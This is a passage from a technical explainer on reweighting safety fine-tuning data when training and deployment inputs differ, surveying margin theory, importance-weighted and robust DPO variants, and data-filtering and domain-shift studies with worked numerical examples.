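They also prove a bound that applies after a limited amount of training. With $w$ for the true density ratio and $m_i$ for the margin of example $i$ after scaling the parameters to length 1, it has the form

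$$\text{deployment error}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[m_i<\gamma]+\frac{K}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E_p[w^2]}{n}}+\text{a small term}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[m_i<\gamma]$ is 1 when the margin is below a chosen level $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. $K$ depends on the network's depth and the size of its inputs. The square-root factor is the inverse square root of the effective sample size. In the earlier example with 5 percent agentic data, it is 2.7 times as large as it would be without a shift. Weighting the loss can't change this factor, but it can reduce the first term by giving larger margins to the examples that matter most in deployment.

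*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative results to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The paper defines generalized reweighting as any method that takes each step on a weighted average of the training losses, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group is doing worst.

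In linear regression, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change stays within the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such change fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore produces the same final parameters.

Zhai and colleagues prove nearly the same result for very wide networks trained on squared loss, provided each example's weight settles at a positive value. Such networks stay close to their linear approximation throughout training, and the gap between weighted and unweighted training disappears as the width grows. With an L2 penalty, the weighted and unweighted networks differ by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the training error. A penalty too weak to worsen the fit on the training data therefore can't make the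 weights matter much. They prove a similar result for classification, but for wide networks it requires the L2 penalty, because without it the parameters grow forever and the linear approximation breaks down.

The theorems don't cover training that stops early. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods still didn't significantly beat ordinary training on real applications. They suggest getting more data or a better starting point, since both change the solution that training reaches.

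### Ways to preserve the effect

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of the loss. They propose a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ at large margins $m$. With $\alpha=1$, a weight of 10 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, rather than subtracting 2.3 as with an exponential tail, so the weight still matters however large the margins become. In the two-point example, the ratio of the margins approaches the cube root of 10, and the boundary settles at −0.37.

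Because of the cube root, ordinary density ratios can also be too weak for this loss. In a linear model with two clusters of examples, Wang and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero if the weight is about the cube of the class imbalance and the clusters are far enough apart. Under the same conditions, the maximum-margin classifier can be wrong on at least one input in eight. They also trained image classifiers past perfect training accuracy and found that, with weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points on test data. Early stopping improved the weighted versions of both losses, so a developer who stops early has less reason to change the loss.

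Stronger regularization also works, but the result depends on the penalty's strength. Adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss in the two-point example puts the final boundary at −0.28 if $\mu=0.1$ and at −0.15 if $\mu=0.001$. The density ratio is the same in both cases and does not determine which penalty is right. Byrd and Lipton raise this objection to relying on L2 regularization, and it applies equally to early stopping.

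A third approach is to choose the weights by their results. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, point out that even where weights have an effect, exact density ratios are rarely the best choice for a finite dataset, because they make the model depend heavily on a few examples. They study sub-population shift, in which only the proportions of known groups change. In a linear regression where two groups differ only in their average outcome, the best share of the total weight for one group is approximately

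$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}+\eta\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})},$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{deploy}}$ are the group's shares of training and deployment, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $d+1$ is the number of coefficients, $n$ is the number of examples and $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups. Take agentic tasks at 5 percent of training and 60 percent of deployment, with 10,000 examples, 95 coefficients and a noise variance ten times $\Delta^2$. Then $\eta=2$, and each agentic example should get a weight of 4.7 instead of 12. With a million examples, the best weight is 11.8.

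Real networks have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues alternate between training the model with the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on held-out data. They retrained only the last layer of fine-tuned image and text classifiers. Across five existing methods and three datasets, optimised weights did better than each method's usual ones in 12 of 15 cases at the 10 percent significance level. The largest gain was 5.6 percentage points, but most were below 1. The experiment compares two sets of weights under an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the parameters, so it doesn't rule out the objection that weights stop mattering in a network that fits its data perfectly.

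Another analysis of last-layer training, *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025), recommends larger weights than usual. It studies retraining with more examples than parameters, where the layer usually can't separate the data. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the data, its usual weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. With one parameter for every five examples, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is 7, and with two or more parameters for every five examples, no finite weight equalises them. The formulas assume normally distributed classes and squared loss, but weights above the usual ratio also worked better on photographs of faces.

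The two recommendations differ because Holstege and colleagues' formula minimises average error, while Stromberg and colleagues minimise error on the class where it is higher. A developer who cares most about the rare agentic failure may therefore want a larger weight than one who cares about the overall failure rate. Both developers would need held-out agentic examples to find the right weight.

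### What this means for safety fine-tuning

None of these experiments fine-tuned a chat model for safety, so applying them to safety training is a matter of inference.

Typical safety fine-tuning probably stops while weights still have a substantial effect. Supervised fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data, whereas BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to become independent of extreme weights. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found good reason to keep training short. Its models reached their lowest validation loss by about two epochs and then overfitted, and further training also made them worse at following instructions in about half of the cases. The size of the weights' effect would depend on the learning rate and the stopping point, however, so a developer couldn't assume that exact density ratios give the best model for deployment.

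Starting from a pretrained model could make the weights matter more or less. It may let the model fit the safety data in fewer steps, in which case the weights would stop mattering sooner. The closest test is *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT on a dataset of toxic online comments. Giving the rarer class more weight made accuracy on the worst-off group collapse as training continued, and that accuracy could end up no better than without weights. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted to a few heavily weighted examples, which is a different problem from weights having no effect. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. The researchers deliberately trained for longer than usual, to a training loss of about 0.001 on the toxic comments, so the collapse may not occur in a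 normal run.

Reweighting also has little effect on an example that the model already answers safely with near certainty, because the example's gradient is close to zero and stays small even when multiplied by 12. The same weight has a far larger effect on an agentic example that the model gets wrong.

The best evidence that reweighting can matter in a large language model comes from pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics, without changing the data, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose, from 31.40 to 32.27. Larger weights kept improving the maths but eventually reduced general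 knowledge. Each result comes from a single run, but a gain of 11 points is unlikely to be chance.

Safety fine-tuning doesn't bring the loss to zero either, since there are many good ways to word a refusal and the model can't predict which one the data contains. But this doesn't guarantee that reweighting will have a lasting effect. The uncertainty is mostly about wording, while the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses or complies. A model could fit that choice almost perfectly while its average loss remained high. Liang and colleagues, for example, brought OLMoE's harmlessness on disguised requests to 99 or 100 percent by training all its parameters. Such a model may be close to meeting the conditions of the negative theorems on the decision that matters for safety.

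As in the earlier example of asking for confirmation, reweighting has a lasting effect only if something forces the model to compromise between inputs, such as low-rank adapters or a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters. This is true even when the right response is uncertain.

The penalty in RLHF is different, because it applies to the outputs for each prompt. If a developer weights the whole objective, the reward and penalty grow together and the best response to each prompt stays the same. Weighting only the reward by 12 has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by 12 for that prompt. The model can then move further from its starting behaviour on agentic tasks, and unlimited training would not remove this difference. The model may also pick up more of any mistakes the reward model makes on those tasks.

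A direct experiment would fine-tune copies of one chat model on the same mix of chat and agentic safety data, weighting the agentic examples by 1, 4 or 12. Researchers would save each copy after every pass through the data, for perhaps up to twenty passes, and measure how often it fails on new agentic tasks and how confidently it makes the right decision on the training examples. If the differences between the copies shrink as that confidence approaches 100 percent, the margin explanation probably holds for safety training. If the heavily weighted copies become worse than the unweighted one, overfitting to the few agentic examples is the more likely problem.

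## Reweighting safety data compared with adding new data

A developer whose safety data doesn't match deployment can change the weights of existing examples or add new ones. Reweighting takes less work because nobody has to write new responses. Researchers have tried it on alignment data, mostly on preference pairs, and report modest gains. How much reweighting can help depends on whether the existing examples overlap with the deployment input at all.

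### What weights can change in one step

Let $c_i$ be the amount by which one small training step on example $x_i$ changes the output on that same example. When a developer trains on many examples with weights $w_i$, their effects on a deployment input $x'$ add up:

$$\Delta f(x')\approx\sum_i w_i\,c_i\,\mathrm{overlap}(x_i\to x').$$

The developer controls only the $w_i$. If no example overlaps with $x'$, every term is zero, so no choice of weights changes the output.

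Suppose a batch contains 95 chats and 5 agentic examples, each with $c_i=0.01$. A new step in the ledger task has an overlap of 0.6 with each agentic example and none with the chats. Training on the unweighted batch raises the score for that step by $5\times0.01\times0.6=0.03$. Giving the agentic examples a weight of 12 increases the gain to 0.36. Without those five examples, training doesn't change the score, however much weight the chats get.

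In a real model the overlap is rarely exactly zero, but reweighting the examples can't increase it. With an overlap of 0.01, training that raises the refusal score on one example from 0 to 10 raises the deployment score by only about 0.1. The model then refuses the training request 99.995 percent of the time, so the example produces almost no gradient, and giving it more weight has little further effect. Adding examples can work. If 100 examples each have an overlap of 0.01 with the deployment input and no overlap with one another, training on all of them raises the deployment score by about 10, as long as the overlaps stay the same.

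The zero result lasts for the whole training run if the deployment input depends only on parameters that no safety example affects. If the overlap is zero only because positive and negative contributions cancel, the result may last only one step, since the gradients change as the model trains.

The formula also covers DPO if $f$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss on one pair as $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla f$, where $\Delta$ is how much training has raised $f$ so far. With $\beta=0.1$, the coefficient's magnitude falls from 0.05 for a new pair to 0.0007 once $\Delta$ reaches 50, so here too, reweighting a pair has little effect once the model has learned it.

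### Importance-weighted DPO

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied density ratios to preference training in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*. Each training example has a prompt $x$, two responses and a label $b$, which is 1 if people prefer the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. Their method, IW-DPO, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,\ell\big],\qquad w=\frac{q(x,y_1,y_2,b)}{p(x,y_1,y_2,b)},\qquad \ell=-\log\sigma\big(b\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big),$$

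where $r(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio, as in ordinary DPO. The weight covers prompts, responses and labels together, so the method doesn't need to assume that the right response stays the same. It does assume that the training distribution covers everything deployment can produce.

Estimating the weights requires a small validation set of labelled pairs that resemble deployment data. As in Fang and colleagues' method, the weights come from the model being trained. One version, IW-DPO-L, compares the losses of training and validation pairs, and the other, IW-DPO-R, compares the rewards $r$ of the two responses in each pair across the two sets.

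At the start of training, the trained and starting models are normally identical, so every reward is 0 and every loss is $\log 2$. The weights can't favour any pair until training makes the losses differ. The loss also doesn't fully measure what a pair contributes. Two pairs with the same loss have the same coefficient in the DPO gradient, but it may be that only one of them changes parameters that matter in deployment.

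The researchers simulated three kinds of shift.

| Scenario | Training data | Deployment | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | Helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful and harmless responses | SafeRLHF |
| Cultural preferences | American and Indian preference labels | Indian preference labels | CALI |
| Science questions | Science fiction and science prompts | Science | SHP |

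According to Lodkaew and colleagues' poster, IW-DPO improved the overall win rate by about 4 percent over standard DPO. The gain was smaller for cultural preferences than in the other two scenarios. The reward version produced clearer differences between the weights, and the choice of density-ratio estimator had little effect. Performance fell as the shift became more severe.

In all three scenarios, the training data contained examples of the kind deployment required. The experiments therefore show that weighting can be used to pick out useful examples from a mixture, which is easier than making up for missing ones. Having fewer useful examples to pick out could explain the decline under severe shifts. A developer with a labelled validation set could also train on it directly, and would want to know whether that works as well as using it to set weights.

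### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust training minimises the loss on the worst-case distribution within some distance of the training data, so it needs no sample from deployment. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) develops two versions of DPO that use this method.

Their KLDPO method measures distance by KL divergence and gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. With $\tau=0.5$, a pair with a loss of 1.2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. Their WDPO method uses Wasserstein distance, which allows examples to move to nearby points where there is no data. In practice, this becomes a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the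 distance measure may not match what people consider similar, and that robustness to the shifts a method represents isn't universal alignment.

The theory for both methods requires the training pairs to vary in every direction of the model's feature space, so it does not cover the no-overlap case. In the simplified model that Xu and colleagues analyse, the gradient of $f$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. If this difference for a deployment pair were perpendicular to that of every training pair, no reweighting of the training pairs could change the output for the deployment pair. Robustness also makes the bound on the error shrink more slowly, as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

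One experiment trained GPT-2 on preferences that emphasised fear and evaluated it on preferences that shifted towards anger. Standard DPO performed worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust methods stayed stable. In another experiment, KLDPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. Neither experiment measured refusals of harmful requests.

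A high loss can also mean that a label is wrong. Suppose 1 percent of pairs have wrong labels and a loss of 3, while the rest have a loss of 0.3. With $\tau=0.5$, KLDPO gives the mislabelled pairs 69 percent of the total weight. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called DoRA in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*. DoRA multiplies each example's loss by a score for how closely its responses resemble those people prefer, so a high-loss example with poor responses counts for less. Adding DoRA to DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 72.9 to 75.4 percent on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Mistral-7B's win rate rose only from 74.8 to 75.4 percent, well within the reported uncertainty.

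### Ratios between responses

DoRA computes its score with a classifier, much as a developer would estimate a density ratio for inputs. But its classifier compares preferred responses with other responses to the same prompt. DoRA therefore corrects a shift in how training responses were written without changing the mix of prompts.

The same is true of BSO, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe as safety alignment by density-ratio matching. They start from a model $\pi^*$ that maximises helpfulness minus a penalty $C$ for unsafe responses, while staying close to a reference model. For the more helpful response $y_w$ and the less helpful response $y_l$, they show that

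$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l)}{P(y_l\succ y_w)}\right)^{1/\beta}e^{-C(s_w-s_l)/\beta},$$

where $P(y_w\succ y_l)$ is the probability that people find $y_w$ more helpful, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. BSO trains the model to match this ratio. If the reference model finds both responses equally likely, people prefer the unsafe one by four to one, $C=3$ and $\beta=1$, the ratio is $4e^{-3}=0.20$. The trained model should then give the safe response five times as often.

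Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's probability cancels out of the target ratio. The ratio would stay the same even if agentic prompts became 12 times as common in deployment.

When preparing data for BSO, Nguyen and colleagues also swap the preference label if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe. Swapping the label reverses the direction of the update, which importance weights can't do because they are positive and only change how much a pair counts.

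Other methods with similar names also concern responses rather than inputs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) multiplies the loss by a clipped ratio to counter the model's drift from its reference version. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) uses a density ratio to learn which outputs are preferable without assuming a model of how people compare them. Correcting a shift in inputs requires a separate weight for the inputs.

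### Safety Optimal Transport

One published method does compute weights from internal states, for the related problem of customers who fine-tune a safety-trained model on data that includes harmful examples. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) calls it Safety Optimal Transport. A frozen copy of the safety-trained model processes every example, and the method measures the distance between two examples as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their last-layer activations at the final token. The optimal transport distance between two datasets, $\mathrm{OT}$, is the lowest average distance over which examples would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The weights minimise

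$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w,Q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w,M).$$

Here $P_w$ is the weighted customer data, $Q$ is a set of 50 verified safe examples from the customer's task, and $M$ is a set of 5,000 harmful examples from a public dataset. The weights move $P_w$ closer to $Q$ and further from $M$. The method then discards the 20% of examples with the lowest weights and trains on the rest with renormalised weights.

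The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general instructions, of which a tenth were harmful examples. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 |
| A random 80% of the data | 0.360 |
| Learned weights, no examples discarded | 0.377 |
| Lowest-weighted fifth discarded, rest weighted equally | 0.205 |
| Full method | 0.197 |
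| Full method, with general safe examples as $Q$ | 0.543 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from discarding examples. Reweighting alone did slightly worse than dropping a random fifth of the data. The renormalisation may explain this, because it makes each final weight proportional to $e^{w_i}$, where $w_i$ is the example's original weight and the original weights of all 5,000 examples sum to 1. If the code follows this formula, the final weights are almost equal. An example with 50 times the average original weight has $w_i=0.01$, which makes its final weight only about 1 percent higher than average.

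Using general safe examples as the reference set made the model more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning did. The safe examples came from BeaverTails, which consists largely of questions on dangerous subjects and also supplied the harmful examples in $M$. Because they shared a subject, the harmful examples may well have been the customer examples closest to the reference set. An internal state can easily reflect a text's subject more than whether the response is safe, so weights based on it need a reference set from the right task.

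### Training on the target domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied the effect of adding data from the new domain instead. In their safety test, the original training data covered cybercrime, and the target domain was violence and physical harm. They created new data without human labels by having a larger model answer prompts from the target domain and treating its answers as preferred over the originals.

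The training methods compared include GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and KTO, which trains on individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable. The safety score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

| Model and training | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 38.4 | 32.9 |
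| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO on cybercrime preferences | 43.9 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO on synthetic violence preferences | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, base model | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, KTO on cybercrime preferences | 74.5 | 76.5 |

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, refusal learned on cybercrime seems to have transferred to violence, although they conclude that it didn't. GRPO on cybercrime data raised Llama's score by only 5.5 points on cybercrime, but it also raised the violence score by 6.6 points. KTO produced a large gain on cybercrime in OLMo, and nearly three-quarters of that gain appeared on violence too. These results suggest that the problem was instead how little GRPO improved Llama on cybercrime in the first place. The original data labels only which of two responses is safer, so some of the preferred responses may themselves be unsafe.

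Training on synthetic violence data also made Llama almost perfectly safe on cybercrime, so the larger model's better answers may have mattered more than the subject of the prompts. Testing this would require training Llama on the larger model's answers to cybercrime prompts and evaluating it on violence, which the study didn't do.

The researchers did run this control for summaries, where the shift was from Reddit posts to news articles. After supervised fine-tuning on the original Reddit data, Llama's summaries of news beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time. Synthetic Reddit summaries raised this to 44 percent and synthetic news summaries to 83 percent, so most of the benefit came from training on news. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked as well as all of it.

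New data also has drawbacks. After preference training on synthetic summaries, the model's answers to the same prompt became nearly identical in meaning, and about 10 percent of its summaries followed one stock pattern, compared with 0.2 percent of human-written ones. Reinforcement learning preserved more variety. The moderation score used for safety also doesn't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

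### Choosing a remedy

Which remedy fits depends on whether the deployment input shares a pathway with the safety data and how many examples train that pathway.

| Mismatch | Example | What weights do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pathway, rare data | Agentic tasks are 5% of training but use mostly the same parts as chat | Speed up learning on agentic tasks | Moderate weights, if any |
| Separate pathway, a few examples | Only 20 ledger tasks train the experts that process ledgers | Train those experts harder on the same 20 tasks | More ledger tasks, with moderate weights meanwhile |
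| Separate pathway, no examples | No safety example trains those experts | Nothing | New examples that activate them |
| Right response differs by context | One company allows a transfer that another forbids | Favour one company's answer, if the data has both | State the rule in the input and add examples of each rule |

If the safety data and deployment inputs use the same internal pathway, ordinary training may eventually reach the same result as reweighting, because the effect of weighting examples can fade once the model fits all its training data.

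When a separate pathway handles some inputs, the precision of what it learns depends on how many examples train it. Suppose the model has to learn that asking for confirmation is right in 90 percent of ledger tasks. With 20 tasks, the standard error of that estimate is 6.7 percentage points, and giving those tasks more weight doesn't reduce it. Adding 480 more tasks reduces it to 1.3 points.

If no existing safety example trains the pathway that deployment inputs use, the new data has to activate that pathway, but it needn't resemble deployment inputs. Training on Anthropic's advice data, which contained no agentic tasks, improved an agent's behaviour. When the right response depends on context, the data must show both responses. For example, Murray and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's false denials by adding questions about real inventions.

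A developer could distinguish the first three cases by taking some deployment inputs with known correct responses and calculating each training example's term in the sum at the start of this section. If thousands of examples contribute, the pathway is shared. If 20 examples supply nearly all of the predicted change, the pathway is separate and has little data. The fourth case requires checking labels, because two inputs can have 100 percent overlap and still need different responses.

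### The costs of weighting

Large weights make training noisier. In the earlier example, agentic tasks make up 5 percent of training and have a weight of 12. A random batch of 64 examples contains about three agentic ones, and nearly 4 percent of batches contain none, so the agentic share of the training signal varies widely from step to step. Sampling agentic examples more often, so that they fill 60 percent of every batch, gives the same average gradient with less noise.

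Sampling doesn't reduce the risk of overfitting, though. If the dataset has 10,000 examples, 500 of them agentic, the model trains on each agentic example 12 times for every 10,000 examples it processes. The model may memorise the wording of those tasks, along with any mistakes in their labels. In DPO, a higher weight doesn't guarantee that the safe response becomes more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can both fall while the gap between them grows.

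Weights can also make the model worse on common inputs. Consider a harmless chat message that the model should answer, and a batch of 95 chats that teach it to answer and 5 agentic examples that teach it to stop. Each example changes its own refusal score by 0.01, downwards for the chats and upwards for the agentic examples. The message has an overlap of 0.2 with the chats and 0.3 with the agentic examples. Without weights, its refusal score changes by

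$$-95\times0.01\times0.2+5\times0.01\times0.3=-0.175.$$

With weights of 0.42 for the chats and 12 for the agentic examples, the first term shrinks to −0.08 and the second grows to 0.18. Their sum raises the refusal score by 0.10, so the weighted step pushes the model towards refusing a harmless message. Later steps may correct this if the model can tell the two kinds of input apart, but a developer who gives agentic examples more weight should still test the model on ordinary chat.
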